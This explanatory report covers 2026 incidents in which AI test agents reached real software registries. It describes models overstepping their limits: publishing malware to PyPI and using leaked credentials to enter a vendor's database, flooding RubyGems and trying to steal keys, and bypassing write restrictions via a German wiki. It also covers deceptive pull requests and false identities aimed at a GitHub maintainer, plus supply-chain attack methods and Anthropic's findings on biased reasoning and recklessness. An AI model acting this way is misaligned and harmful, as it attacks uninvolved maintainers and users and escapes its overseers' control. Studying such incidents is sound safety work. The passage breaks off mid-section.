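# Irreversible harm from AI agents tested on public software registries and repositories

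## How public software registries work and why test agents can reach them

Most modern software contains code that its developers did not write. Programmers get ready-made components, called packages, from registries, which are public services for publishing and installing them. The best known are PyPI for Python, npm for JavaScript and RubyGems for Ruby. Much of the source code for these packages is public on GitHub, a website where projects store their code and discuss changes to it.

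In 2026 several test agents put their own work on public software registries and repositories. A test agent is an AI model that acts through software tools while its developer or an outside evaluator is testing it. A model from Anthropic published a malicious package on PyPI. Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) concluded in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems* that agents from OpenAI submitted over 2,000 packages to RubyGems in two days. An agent in a British government test tried to get malicious code into a public project on GitHub. Some of the damage from such episodes is easy to repair. For example, a registry can delete a package, and a company can replace a stolen password. Harm is irreversible when nothing done later can undo it, as when private data has reached someone who keeps a copy. How much of the harm is irreversible depends first of all on how registries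 work.

### What happens when someone installs a package

A package is a named, versioned bundle of code that other software can install. To publish one, a programmer opens an account with the registry and uploads the bundle with a short description that gives its name, its version number and the other packages it needs to run. The registry stores the files and adds the name to its index, and from then on anyone can download them. Nobody at the registry has to approve a new package before it is published. There are some checks, but they can be limited. PyPI, for example, rejects malformed uploads and disposable email addresses, but neither check depends on what the code does.

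A user can install a package with one command, which gives the package's name to an installer program (pip for Python, or npm for JavaScript, which has the same name as its registry). The installer looks up the package in the registry, identifies the other packages it requires, and downloads them all. A person who asks for one package may therefore receive many, from publishers they have never heard of. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that an average npm package implicitly trusts 79 others.

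Installing a package can also run the publisher's code before the user uses the package. In Python, this depends on the package's format. Some packages come as source code that the user's machine has to build. According to the documentation of the installer pip, it builds them by calling a setup script inside the package. The publisher writes that script and so decides what it does. Other packages, called wheels, come already built. Pip has nothing to build for these, so their code runs only when a program loads it.

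npm long had its own version of this. It ran any installation scripts in a package automatically and with the full privileges of the user, so a script could read that user's files and send them over the network. Only 2.2% of npm packages declare such scripts, according to *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?*, but the effects of a single script spread to every project that depends on the package.

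Attackers have relied heavily on install-time code. Guo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, ran their own detector on new PyPI packages from March to June 2024 and found 219 malicious ones that two standard databases did not list. PyPI confirmed and removed all of them. In 94.4% the harmful code ran at installation, and in another 4.2% it ran when a program first loaded the package. The sample includes only packages that one tool could detect, and that tool analyses only Python code, so the true share may differ, but it would have to be far lower for install-time code not to be the norm.

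npm has since changed its default. From version 12, which came out in July 2026, the installer no longer runs these scripts unless the user allows them, as GitHub's *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026) announced. GitHub, which owns npm, explained that attackers use install scripts to steal credentials (passwords, keys and access tokens) without waiting for anyone to use the package. The new default takes away that head start. It does nothing about harmful code in the body of a package, which still runs once a program calls on it, and users can switch the scripts back on for packages they trust.

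People don't always run the install command themselves. The designers of registries assumed that a human would decide to run it some number of times a day, an assumption that PyPI (2026) describes as long outdated. Automated build systems install packages each time they assemble a program, AI agents install them on people's behalf, and security firms install them to check for malware. A new package with no reputation can therefore end up on real machines without any human having chosen it.

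### Repositories and pull requests

A repository stores a project's source code and the history of changes to it. Anyone can read a public repository on GitHub, but strangers normally cannot alter it. They can instead copy the project, change the copy, and send the owners a pull request, which GitHub's *Pull requests* defines as a proposal to merge code changes into a project. The project's maintainers, who decide what enters it, then review the proposal and accept or refuse it. If they refuse, the main code stays the same and the project's users do not receive the proposed changes.

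People review a new PyPI package only after it is available, if at all, whereas on GitHub a maintainer must approve a proposed change before it reaches users. In the test run by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), an agent tried to get malicious code approved in a real project, and a human maintainer spotted the code and rejected it, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Proposed code can still run before maintainers review it. A pull request to a public project is visible as soon as someone opens it, so a reader can copy and run the code before the maintainers decide whether to accept it. Many projects also run automatic tests on incoming proposals, and a badly configured test can execute a stranger's code with the project's own privileges. GitHub counted this among the most common weaknesses in such automation and changed a default in June 2026 to block its usual form.

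### A commons with a small staff

In autumn 2026 PyPI's front page counted 928,990 projects, just over 10 million releases and 1,135,222 users. PyPI reported in August that it handles about 13 billion requests a day, including file downloads. The Open Source Security Foundation's *Open Infrastructure Is Not Free, Part II* (2026) says that the public registries together will serve more than 10 trillion downloads in 2026, which is over a billion an hour. The statement lists twelve organisations, including the foundation itself and the bodies behind PyPI and RubyGems.

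LWN's *Open Infrastructure is Not Free* describes the registries as commons. Almost anyone can publish to them and anyone can install from them for free, while very few people do much of the upkeep. At PyPI, one and a half full-time employees handle feature development, security reports and daily maintenance, and one more answers support requests. A single engineer works full time on infrastructure for the whole Python Software Foundation, the charity behind PyPI. Donated computing keeps the bills near zero, and an outside funder pays for the security engineer post. Maria (2026) recalled in *Dispatch from PyPI Land* that account recovery requests were four months behind before the support post existed. According to LWN, RubyGems relied mainly on volunteers for most of its existence.

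With that staff, a registry can't review every package before it is published. By OpenSSF's count, PyPI is gaining nearly 900 new packages a day in 2026, not including new versions of existing packages. When abuse gets out of hand, the registry may be left with only measures that also block honest publishers. *CHASE* (2026) recounts that PyPI temporarily suspended new uploads in March 2024 after a flood of malware with names that imitated popular packages. A company whose test agent reaches a registry, even by accident, takes up the time of people who never agreed to take part in the test.

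### Capture-the-flag tasks and missing filters

The agents in the PyPI and GitHub cases were working on capture-the-flag tasks, in which the tester hides secret data, the "flag", on a target machine and the agent has to break in and retrieve it. According to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), the model usually receives a fictional scenario and an objective, but no prescribed method. The target normally sits in a simulated network, called a cyber range. The test's scope is the set of systems and people that the agent has permission to act on.

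Developers and governments run such tests to find out, ideally before release, what a model could do for an attacker. They therefore switch off the misuse filters, known in the industry as classifiers, that block dangerous behaviour in the public versions. With the filters on, a tester could not easily tell whether a model that did poorly lacked the skill or had been blocked. AISI and Anthropic both say, in essence, that they switch the filters off to measure the underlying model's capability.

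Models tested with the filters off still have some restraints. In Anthropic's own incidents, the models kept their safety training, which shapes the model itself, and lacked only the classifiers and monitoring that surround the public versions. Anthropic says its public safeguards would have blocked the behaviour, but concedes that testing without them is safe only inside a properly contained environment. Such tests therefore depend heavily on the network boundary.

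Such tests are often run offline, including most of Anthropic's cybersecurity evaluations. AISI connected its test to the internet for realism. A capable human attacker can go online and download tools, so an agent without a connection may look weaker than it would be in practice. AISI had judged the risk acceptable with earlier generations of models, and it admits that it did not revisit that judgement quickly enough as the models improved.

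### Three ways onto the internet

AISI deliberately gave its agents access. Anthropic's agents had access by mistake because the company and Irregular, an outside firm that supplied the test environment, misunderstood each other about the set-up and left machines online that should have been offline. A misconfiguration at Irregular also gave another developer's models internet access, as OpenAI (2026) disclosed. A separate group of OpenAI's models exploited a previously unknown software flaw to escape an isolated environment, then entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. OpenAI had missed or failed to act on several earlier signs that its models were escaping their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

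These routes call for different remedies, and the route also affects how to judge the agent. An agent that was deliberately given internet access crosses no technical barrier by going online, so it should be judged on whether it stays in scope. AISI's instructions did not fully define that scope. The prompt identified the simulated networks that the agents could attack and named some systems as off limits but, as OpenAI noted, it did not explain how the agents could and could not use the open internet.

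When access was accidental, the instructions were false. Anthropic's prompt told its models that they had no internet connection and set no limits on where to look for the flag, and for most of each run the models treated the real systems they met as part of the exercise. Anthropic therefore argues that its incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, meaning their disposition to act as their makers intend. The argument has some merit, although by the company's own account one older model kept attacking after recognising that its target was real. A clearer prompt and a check of the connection might have prevented much of this, but neither would have fixed the flaw that let OpenAI's models break through a barrier built to contain them.

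### Reading and writing

"Internet access" covers two abilities with very different consequences for other people. Reading from a registry means searching it and downloading packages. Writing means publishing a package or, on GitHub, opening a pull request or posting a message. Anyone can read what is public, but writing requires an account, or a token that lets a program act on an account's behalf. A registry can grant permission to read and permission to write separately. GitHub plans to separate them more strictly from about January 2027, when one class of npm tokens will no longer be able to publish directly. Programs that hold these tokens will still be able to read private packages and submit a release, but a human will have to approve the release before it becomes public.

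An agent that can only read from a registry can still install something harmful on its own test machine, and it adds to the registry's traffic. But its own code does not enter the registry, so no stranger can install that code from there. Once the agent can publish, its package sits in the same index as everyone else's, and installers, build systems and scanners will fetch it like any other. The agent does not need to target anyone. The Anthropic model that published to PyPI did not know that a certain security company existed, yet the company's scanner installed the package and ran the hidden code. Anthropic observed that publishing to the open internet meant the code affected any system that ran it.

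The tests required little of this. AISI opened the internet so that its agents could download tools, and the agents behind the RubyGems uploads were performing web look-ups, according to Kitts and colleagues. Both are forms of reading. A tester could try to allow only downloads, but that is harder to enforce than it sounds, since even a request for a web page sends some information out. After OpenAI's agents used a German wiki as an unintended channel for coordinating with one another, eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Confirms AI Agents Used German Wiki to Bypass Restrictions* warned businesses against treating nominally read-only access as a complete security boundary.

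## A malicious package published to PyPI

On July 18, 2026, Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5 published malware to PyPI while trying to break into a fictional company during a test. Anthropic has reported four incidents in which its models got into real systems during tests, and this one worries it most. The incident is also unusually well documented, because Anthropic released a transcript of the model's reasoning and actions. In July, the company had promised the transcript within a week, but it released it in September with a longer assessment. *Edition 14* of the newsletter readwrite (Hakan, 2026) gives the transcript's length as 1,022 pages.

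### The fictional task and the open connection

The model's task was to hack a fictional company and retrieve a flag. Its prompt wrongly said that it had no internet access and did not say which systems were in scope. The company's network really was simulated, and the model recognised that. Around action 30, however, it used credentials that it had found in the exercise and reached the real internet, which the misconfiguration had left open to it. (An action is one use of a tool, such as running a command, and the whole run went to action 1,881.)

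The model found setup instructions for new developers in the fictional company's files. One step for staff was to install a Python package from PyPI, and the model read that one simulated user would do so periodically. Nobody had registered the package's name, so the model could upload a malicious package under it and wait for the simulated user to install it. The package would then collect credentials from the target's system. The model settled on this plan between actions 60 and 69.

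Anthropic is unsure whether the exercise's designers intended this solution, but considers it plausible. The plan would have harmed nobody in a sealed network with an imitation of PyPI, but anyone could install the package from the real PyPI.

The package was named mlflow-ui, which sounds like part of MLflow, a real machine-learning tool that people downloaded more than 778,000 times that same day, by Hakan's count. OSV's *MAL-2026-10779* (2026), an entry in a public database of software flaws and malware, notes that the package also listed the MLflow community as its author, though it had none of the tool's functions. The name came from the exercise, but the package the model built contained the false author details, which could have misled a real developer who came across it.

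### More than 1,300 actions before publication

The model needed a PyPI account to publish the package, and getting one took up most of the run. From about action 85 to action 300, it tried one email provider after another. From 300 to 560, it looked for a phone number to register an email address, and for money to pay for the number. It tried credentials for online payment processors and searched for cryptocurrency, without success. It obtained an account another way and published the package between actions 1,395 and 1,450. The first upload came more than 1,300 actions after the decision to publish, a gap of about 70% of the run.

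Early on, at action 81, the model noted that PyPI's registration page seemed to be on the real internet. In the next step it reasoned that uploading the package to the real PyPI would be an attack on real users, "NOT okay, and surely not the intended solution". It then concluded that the internet it was using was probably simulated. According to Anthropic, it gave two reasons. It did not recognise the certificate authorities, which vouch for the identity of websites, and the systems showed a date in 2026, which it took as proof that the environment was staged. Both the authorities and the date were genuine.

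After that, the model interpreted new evidence to fit the same conclusion. At action 396, still looking for money, it speculated that the simulation's cryptocurrency processor might have a button for pretend payments. It never systematically tested whether the internet it had reached was real.

Anthropic pointed out in July that cybersecurity exercises often include realistic details, so a realistic-looking target does not prove that a test has gone wrong. This is a fair defence of the model's first few steps, but a weak one for continuing, despite its difficulties, through several hundred more to open accounts with outside services and look for funds. Even in July, Anthropic thought that a human participant who had gone to such lengths would probably have realised that the package registry was real.

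### Fifteen hosts and one live database

The model published three versions of the package, and 15 outside hosts installed it. Anthropic believes that all 15 belonged to security vendors scanning new packages in isolated environments. The package did to these hosts what the model had designed it to do to the fictional company's hosts.

One vendor's scanner leaked its access credentials while installing the package. Between actions 1,456 and 1,560, the model collected credentials and used that scanner's to get into the vendor's live database. Anthropic has not named the vendor. StepSecurity, which sells protection against this kind of attack, says it was not the vendor, and Sharma (2026) wrote in *Anthropic Incident* that Anthropic had confirmed this to the company in writing.

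The vendor's own set-up contributed to the damage. Anthropic said in July that the scanner seemed to have treated packages from PyPI as safe to install. noze's *Anthropic corrects the diagnosis on its cyber incidents* recommends that security firms keep any secrets that would be useful elsewhere off machines meant for running hostile code. The advice is sound, and the other 14 hosts apparently did not leak anything that the model could use in this way. But the vendor was examining new packages to protect other people from malicious ones, and it had not agreed to take part in Anthropic's test.

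The model had aimed at a simulated user of an invented company, and nobody at Anthropic could have listed the organisations at risk, because the list depended on who happened to install a new package that Saturday. The model didn't know about the vendor when it uploaded the package, so it exposed the vendor by accident. That ignorance explains less well what the model did once the credentials arrived, when it deliberately used them to enter the vendor's database. It still described its surroundings as simulated and took the scanners for scripted actors in the exercise.

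### Who stopped the package

PyPI removed the package in under an hour. Anthropic wrote in July that the package had been online for roughly an hour, and the first version of the September assessment gave the time as about 90 minutes. Anthropic corrected this to less than an hour on September 10.

Hakan retrieved PyPI's public change log and found that PyPI had quarantined the project within 18 minutes of its creation. Quarantine temporarily stops people from installing a suspect package while the registry reviews it. This timing is compatible with the less precise time given for the package's removal if PyPI quarantined the package first and deleted it later.

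Accounts differ on who or what stopped the package. Anthropic wrote that PyPI's security systems removed it automatically. Hakan reported in the Austrian newspaper *Der Standard* that a man in Vienna had stopped it. *KI außer Kontrolle* (2026), in the Austrian newspaper *Heute*, also credits a Viennese security expert with finding the malware and warning of it, under a headline about a "digital inferno" averted.

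The accounts probably don't conflict. The project was created at 11:27 UTC, according to the log. OSV dates its malware entry to 11:43 and lists two sources, an individual who filed a report that day and an Amazon scanning service that added its findings ten days later. PyPI had quarantined the project by about 11:45. In an April report on attacks on two other packages, PyPI (2026) described how reports from trusted outsiders can trigger its automatic quarantine. Most likely, then, a person recognised the malware and reported it, and PyPI's software blocked it without waiting for a member of staff.

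Some of this is inference. The malware entry gives only a username for the reporter, so it does not prove that this was the man in Vienna, and the timestamps do not prove that the report triggered the block. If the sequence is right, Anthropic's description was accurate but left out the person who detected the package, and the speed of the response depended on someone outside PyPI looking at new packages around lunchtime on a Saturday.

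### From operational failure to biased reasoning

In July, Anthropic blamed the model's conduct on operations more than alignment, because the false prompt had led the models, "arguably reasonably" in its words, to take real systems for simulations. But it added that how far Mythos 5 had gone fell short of ideal behaviour. In *When AI doesn’t know the target is real*, written for the security company Sophos, McKerchar saw the same problem as in the escape of OpenAI's models to Hugging Face, which he had called a story more about containment than about an attacker.

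On August 31 Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) announced an in-depth analysis, and the September assessment was harsher. Anthropic now finds two forms of misalignment in the incidents. Biased reasoning means that a model interprets evidence selectively, in ways that justify what it is doing. Recklessness is a tendency to keep trying to solve the task even when this could cause harm. The company also conceded that its July claims about what the model believed were too strong, because they were based only on what the model had said it believed.

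The main evidence for biased reasoning is that the model could evidently recognise the signs of a real system but hardly ever did so during the task. Anthropic showed separate instances of Mythos 5 the outputs that the model had received from its tools during the run, such as website responses, one at a time and without the rest of the transcript. These instances judged that 79% of the outputs probably came from real systems. During the run, the model had clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, or about 1%.

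The two figures are not quite comparable. Anthropic asked the separate instances whether each output was real or simulated, but nobody asked the model during the run, and in 27% of cases its reasoning did not address the question. In 72% of cases, however, the model explicitly described the output as part of the simulation, so the missing question explains only part of the gap. More seriously, the separate instances did not see the earlier context, which included the prompt's false statement about the internet. A model that trusts its instructions has some reason to read ambiguous evidence as simulated, so the comparison alone cannot distinguish this reasonable trust from bias.

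Another Anthropic experiment helps separate these explanations. Researchers paused the transcript at many points and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to uploading the package, it acknowledged the possibility in about 88% of its answers. This fell to around 15% by action 250 and was close to zero when the model published the package. The false statement was in the prompt from the start, so it cannot explain the decline, and evidence that the internet was real kept growing throughout. The model's earlier commitment to the plan is a better explanation.

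The model admitted possible harm in 27% of cases when the researchers described a question as a private note that the operators would not see, compared with 13% otherwise. When it admitted some chance of harm and the researchers asked why it was carrying on, it withdrew the admission 56% of the time and stopped or limited its actions only 7% of the time. In one exchange, it first put the chance that its target was real at 5%, but when challenged it called that number a lazy hedge and lowered it to 1 or 2%.

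None of this proves that the model knew it was attacking real systems and lied about it. Anthropic found no evidence that the model was aware of being misleading, and no attempt to conceal its actions. The company also used tools that translate a model's internal activity into words. In 234 actions the model had explicitly called its environment simulated, and in 44 of these the tools picked up a signal that the environment was real. Anthropic treats this as weak evidence because such tools can misdescribe the model's internal activity.

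The case for recklessness is simpler, because it does not depend on what the model believed. The model wrote at action 82 that the upload would be a real attack if the internet was real, and it went ahead without finding out. In Anthropic's replays of the run, stronger hints that the systems were real made the model more likely to mention possible harm but did not significantly change its actions. However, an unambiguous statement that its target was live did stop the original upload plan.

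Anthropic could not find a single cause in the model's training, but it calls leaving out some tasks designed to teach appropriate limits a mistake, and thinks this probably contributed to the model's unusual misalignment. Some of these tasks were impossible, and the model was rewarded only for accepting failure. Anthropic had trained one version of Mythos 5 on some of the tasks and another on none of them, and had also penalized the second version for asking unnecessary questions. It chose the second version because employees found it much more usable and there was weak evidence that the tasks made the model lazier. In a later experiment, a version trained on a wider range of such tasks averaged about 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, while the released model averaged 4.1.

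The September explanation is better supported than the first but does not fully replace it. Anthropic still names the configuration error as the immediate cause and believes that proper isolation would have prevented the incidents. The error explains how the model reached PyPI, but not why it took more than a thousand actions to get a package onto it after writing that doing so might be a real attack. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI systems, has agreed to investigate with wide access to transcripts and staff, and others can check Anthropic's reading of this run against the public transcript.

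### How the run ended

After entering the vendor's database, the model kept trying to complete its original task, and from action 1,685 it worked on another malicious package. No one intervened, because neither Anthropic nor Irregular knew at the time that the test was connected to the internet. The run ended at action 1,881, when the session timed out while the model was still preparing the new package.

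## Mass uploads to RubyGems

Two months before Anthropic's model published its package on PyPI, OpenAI's agents uploaded more than 2,000 packages to RubyGems. Few people seem to have installed them. The uploads mainly affected the people who run the registry, who spent days cleaning up and closed the site to new users in the meantime.

### Six weeks of uploads

Kitts and colleagues reconstructed the sequence of events from the public packages. They date the earliest package to May 5, 2026, and the first one with "oai" in its name to May 8. The mass uploads took place on May 11 and 12. RubyGems disabled new registrations on May 12. The next day it reported that the spam had stopped and that it had removed more than 500 malicious packages, and it reopened registrations on May 16. The agents uploaded five more packages on May 26 and 27 and another 83 on June 18. Neither batch seems to have disrupted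 the service.

The agents submitted over 2,000 packages, but the registry reported removing only about 500, and it is not clear why. In *RubyGems May Attack*, a summary for the security firm Gridinsoft, Adlam points out that neither number counts infected users but does not explain why they differ. The registry's figure may be an early count. The two figures may also use different units, since one package can have several versions.

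Cataloguing the packages took longer than removing them. OSV's *MAL-2026-8159* (2026), a malware entry for one of the "oai" packages, is dated July 7, nearly three weeks after the last known upload.

### Packages used as storage

The security company Socket published *GemStuffer Campaign Abuses RubyGems as Exfiltration Channel Targeting UK Local Government* (Edwards, 2026) on May 13, four months before anyone publicly linked the packages to OpenAI. Socket named the campaign GemStuffer (Ruby packages are called gems) and tracked 155 packages and versions. Their scripts collected pages from the websites where three London councils, Lambeth, Southwark and Wandsworth, publish meeting calendars and agendas. The scripts then published the pages on RubyGems inside new packages, using the registry as free file storage.

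Edwards concluded that the packages did not appear designed to infect large numbers of developers. Many had few or no downloads, and the code was repetitive and conspicuous. Their purpose puzzled him because much of the material was already public. He thought the campaign might be spam, a trial version of a self-spreading worm, a scraper that used the registry for storage, or a deliberate test of how far a registry could be abused.

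The scraper explanation now has the most support. OpenAI has since said that its agents used RubyGems to access the internet, which suggests that they couldn't open the pages in the ordinary way and used the registry as a relay. Kitts and colleagues don't claim to know why the agents did this, because they could examine the packages but not the agents' reasoning, which only OpenAI has.

Other parts of the May analysis now look less certain. Edwards took one detail of the code as a sign of an experienced Ruby programmer. He also thought the campaign used several registry keys so that it could continue if RubyGems revoked one. But if many agents were working at once, different agents could have been using different accounts, which would be enough to explain the keys.

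He also advised companies to find out how the scripts had got onto their machines. That was prudent at the time, but at least some of the scripts ran elsewhere. Kitts and colleagues found that the agents had run their own code on the servers of RubyDoc.info, which provides documentation for Ruby packages. According to Adlam, scripts running there fetched the council pages without any developer having to install a package.

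### The attempt to steal keys

Kitts and colleagues report that, besides storing web pages in packages, the agents used some packages to try to exploit a previously unknown flaw in the RubyGems server and steal users' API keys, a kind of access token. The researchers don't know whether any attempt succeeded.

RubyGems found the flaw independently and fixed it on July 9. RubyGems' *Security advisory* (2026) explains that the server could give one account's key to another person for up to an hour. Only people who signed in with an old version of Ruby's package tool were at risk, but they accounted for 18% of sign-ins through that tool in July. The registry revoked the keys of the affected type.

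RubyGems found no sign in its access logs that anyone had maliciously used a stolen key, though it acknowledges that the logs cover only a recent window. In September it said it had found no evidence that the agents' attempts succeeded, according to Adlam's summary of its statement. Aaron Patterson, one of Ruby's core developers, reviewed the code and noticed that it could fall back on a key already in the package, so a script that published something had not necessarily stolen anyone's key.

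A stolen key could have turned a nuisance into an attack on users. Adlam notes that its holder could not have overwritten existing releases but could have published new versions of the owner's packages. People who trusted those packages might then have installed the new versions as routine updates.

### Tracing the packages to OpenAI

Jonas Wiedermann-Möller first noticed that agents had probably uploaded to RubyGems, and Kitts and colleagues followed up on this. They give several kinds of evidence that OpenAI was involved, some much stronger than others.

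They ran some of the packages through Pangram, a tool for detecting machine-written text, which rated them as entirely AI-generated. This is the weakest evidence. They concede that it does not point to OpenAI in particular, and a human attacker could have asked a model to write the code.

The names are more suggestive. Hundreds of packages had "oai" in their names, 15 listed "oai" as their author, and one listed a contact address that began with "openai". A prankster or a criminal could have added these to incriminate OpenAI. But people who plant false evidence normally want it to be noticed, and these details drew no public notice for four months.

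The best evidence linking the uploads to OpenAI comes from a comparison with agents that had filled a German wiki with messages, also in May. The Hacker News' *OpenAI Agents Linked to RubyGems Campaign That Gained RCE on RubyDoc Servers* (2026) quotes the researchers' finding that the June uploaders accessed 49 of the same files as the wiki agents. The researchers also found 1,397 packages that mentioned a web-reading service the wiki agents had used heavily. The software developer Simon Willison discussed the report by Kitts and colleagues on his blog the next day. He found these similarities the most convincing part of the case because OpenAI had already confirmed that the wiki agents were its own.

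The 49 shared files are hard to explain as coincidence, but they connect the wiki agents only with the small June batch. The agents behind the May flood collected different files, mostly from British local government, which the researchers describe only as very similar in character. The case for linking the May flood to the wiki agents therefore depended on the names and on shared habits, and many other people use the same web-reading service. RubyGems said in September that it could not establish from its own evidence who was responsible.

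OpenAI removed most of the doubt when it told *The Wall Street Journal*, which broke the story on September 11, that its agents had used RubyGems "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager* (Muncaster, 2026) reports this confirmation and the researchers' understanding, from conversations with people in the RubyGems community, that OpenAI had never told them it was responsible.

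The statement confirms less than the researchers alleged. It gives no number of packages, and it mentions neither the attempt to steal keys nor the code that ran on RubyDoc's servers. "Benign" is a fair word for looking up council agendas, but not for trying to steal strangers' keys along the way. One of the agents evidently did not see its own work as benign, since a comment in its code, which Willison quotes, calls the script a "malicious crawler".

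### Training or evaluation

OpenAI has not said exactly what the agents were doing when they reached RubyGems. It promised to keep investigating as part of a wider review of what its agents do "during training and evaluation", so the agents could have been in either. The News International's *OpenAI agents uploaded ‘hundreds of malicious packages’ during testing* (2026) describes the agents as being tested, while Kitts and colleagues call them internal agents.

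The agents on the wiki were working through timed look-up tasks with several rounds of questions, and some tried to predict the next questions. This looks like a graded exercise rather than ordinary work for OpenAI's staff. The researchers believe the RubyGems agents had similar tasks. If so, they too were probably in training or under evaluation, but a graded exercise could be part of either.

An evaluation doesn't change the model, but training rewards it for success. An agent that got its answers through RubyGems during training may therefore have become more likely to try something similar again.

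### Harm to users and harm to the registry

The damage to users of Ruby packages seems to have been slight. Marty Haught of Ruby Central, the nonprofit behind RubyGems, said in May that the campaign involved only newly registered accounts publishing junk, and that no existing package had been compromised. People with accounts could install and publish packages throughout. According to SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Malicious Packages Force RubyGems to Suspend Registrations*, the target was apparently RubyGems itself, not its users.

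Maciej Mensfeld of the RubyGems security team had the same impression, writing on May 12 that the packages were "mostly targeting us", though some carried exploits. According to Risky Bulletin's *RubyGems disables sign-ups after attack on staff*, they contained code meant to run in the browsers of RubyGems developers and steal data from their systems. The newsletter contrasted this with an unrelated attack on npm that week, which spread to around 400 packages within hours and targeted the programmers who used them.

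Because of the flood of uploads, nobody new could open an account at RubyGems, and so publish, for about four days. Downloads and infected machines are good reasons to rank the npm attack as far more harmful, but they don't measure this disruption to the registry. The staff kept registrations closed while they tightened the limits on creating accounts. They also slowed down webhooks, the automatic messages that tell other services about new releases. Kitts and colleagues say that the agents had tried to use webhooks for storage as well.

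RubyGems called the episode a DDoS attack, which means flooding a service with traffic to knock it offline. Risky Bulletin doubted this, and its doubt is supported by the fact that existing users could keep using the registry. But RubyGems could no longer let new users join freely, and that openness is a large part of what makes it a commons.

The RubyGems team also lost working time. Mensfeld wrote on May 12 that the team had "been on this for hours", and that was before most of the clean-up, the checks for stolen keys and the renewed inquiry in September. Ruby Central does not appear to have published a figure for the hours or the cost. Even a modest number of hours would be a burden for a registry that so few people maintain.

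Little of this harm is seriously irreversible. RubyGems deleted packages, blocked accounts and reopened to new users, and a programmer who wanted to publish a first package that week could probably wait. But the hours spent on the cleanup can't be recovered, and they grow with the number of uploads, because someone at the registry has to find each package, work out what it does and remove it, even if nobody installs it. The low download counts in Socket's analysis were good news for users, but they don't reduce this work.

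### The German wiki

AI agents did the same kind of harm to DSEwiki, a small German wiki that is run by volunteers and distributes no software. *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board* (Von Arx, Slade Byrd, Kitts and colleagues, 2026) reports about 18,000 posts by agents on the wiki. The agents saved answers there for one another, coordinated while they worked and shared ways around their restrictions. OpenAI had meant them only to read the web and had tried to block them from writing to it.

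The posts came from more than 3,700 agent identities, according to *KI-Agenten entdecken deutsches Wiki als Kommunikationskanal* (Chris, 2026), a report for the German technology site ifun.de. Some agents impersonated the wiki's moderators. Others noticed that the owner was deleting their messages.

The agents' posts damaged the wiki without any reader having to download anything or lose data. The agents could write posts faster than any person could delete them, and a volunteer had to clear them away. Afterward, the wiki restricted who could write to it, although a wiki depends on letting visitors edit its pages.

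## Malicious pull requests and messages on GitHub

Unlike the agents that uploaded packages to PyPI and RubyGems, one agent in a test by AISI had to persuade a GitHub maintainer, and it tried to do so through deception. The test ran from July 25 to 28, 2026, a week after the PyPI incident, and the same model, Mythos 5, caused most of the problems.

### Nineteen actions in ten runs

AISI was comparing two versions of a cyber range called Doing Life. In the easier version, the agent starts inside the target network. In the harder one, it first has to find a way in. An agent could solve either version without the open internet, according to Pignati's *Not an Isolated Case* (2026), an analysis for the security company NeuralTrust.

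In 122 runs of seven models, AISI found 19 actions on the live internet that went beyond the test's scope. These actions occurred in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of them in its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two in its 35. AISI attributed none to the other five models, which had 44 runs between them.

AISI says the 19 actions clustered into a few connected behaviours and came mainly from one agent's sustained effort. A reader of the technical report, commenting on Schneier's *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges* (2026), counted seven of the actions in a single run. Several others involved an account that agents in different runs shared.

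This also makes the two models harder to compare. The Hacker News' *Claude Mythos 5 Tried to Backdoor a Real Open-Source Project in Testing* (2026) cautions that 17 actions by Mythos 5 against two by GPT-5.6 Sol is "a count, not a rate", because AISI has not shown that it tested the models under matching conditions. Counting runs instead of actions helps a little. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 went out of scope in nine of its 43 runs. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in one of 35. But the runs could influence one another, and in its one out-of-scope run GPT-5.6 Sol used an account that a Mythos 5 agent had left behind.

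### A target chosen by coincidence

The most serious run lasted 34.5 hours. Mythos 5 was attempting the harder version of the range, but AISI had mistakenly given it the instructions for the easier one. These put the intended entry point off limits, so the agent had no permitted way in. *UK Cyber Test*, Gooding's article for the security company Socket, reports that the same error affected the second most serious run. AISI thinks near-impossible tasks push models towards solutions that break the rules. It does not think the error fully explains the behaviour, because agents also went out of scope in some runs with correct instructions.

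The agent searched GitHub for words from the exercise's fictional setting and found a repository that happened to have one in its name. Through activity around that project, it found another developer, whose email domain also appeared in the range's network records. The agent decided that both developers belonged to the exercise. It expected a machine in the range to download the next release of their software automatically, so it planned to put malicious code into that release.

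None of this was true, and neither developer had any connection with AISI. In the PyPI case, the fictional company's documents named the package that the model later published. Here the agent picked out real people by itself, on much weaker evidence.

iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* quotes reasoning in which the agent considered whether its surroundings were real and thought it more likely that GitHub was "genuinely real". It apparently still took the developers for part of the scenario. The length of the run may have contributed. Agents on long tasks periodically summarise their earlier reasoning to save space, and Pignati explains that a summary can turn a suspicion that someone is real into a flat statement that they are simulated.

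AISI said in August that it could not be certain when the agent understood that it was acting in the real world. In later replays of the scenario, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) found that Mythos 5 often gave invalid reasons for thinking its targets were simulated. This reasoning resembles the biased reasoning that Anthropic found in the PyPI run.

### The pull request and the false identities

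The agent mainly targeted myNetwork, a program for scanning networks. It researched the maintainers, created accounts under false names and opened a pull request that hid malware in a working bug fix.

This was an attempted supply-chain attack, in which an attacker tampers with software to reach its users. According to The Hacker News, if the maintainer had accepted the change, the malware could have compromised anyone developing the project and, after the next release, anyone who downloaded the program's installer.

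The agent also used a file-transfer service to send five messages under invented names. Two carried malware, and the others urged the maintainer to accept the change and release it. According to SC Media's *Student thwarted real-world supply chain attack by rogue Mythos 5 agent* (2026), the malware was meant to obtain GitHub credentials so that the agent could approve the change itself. AISI could not establish whether anyone opened the messages.

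### The student who gave the warning

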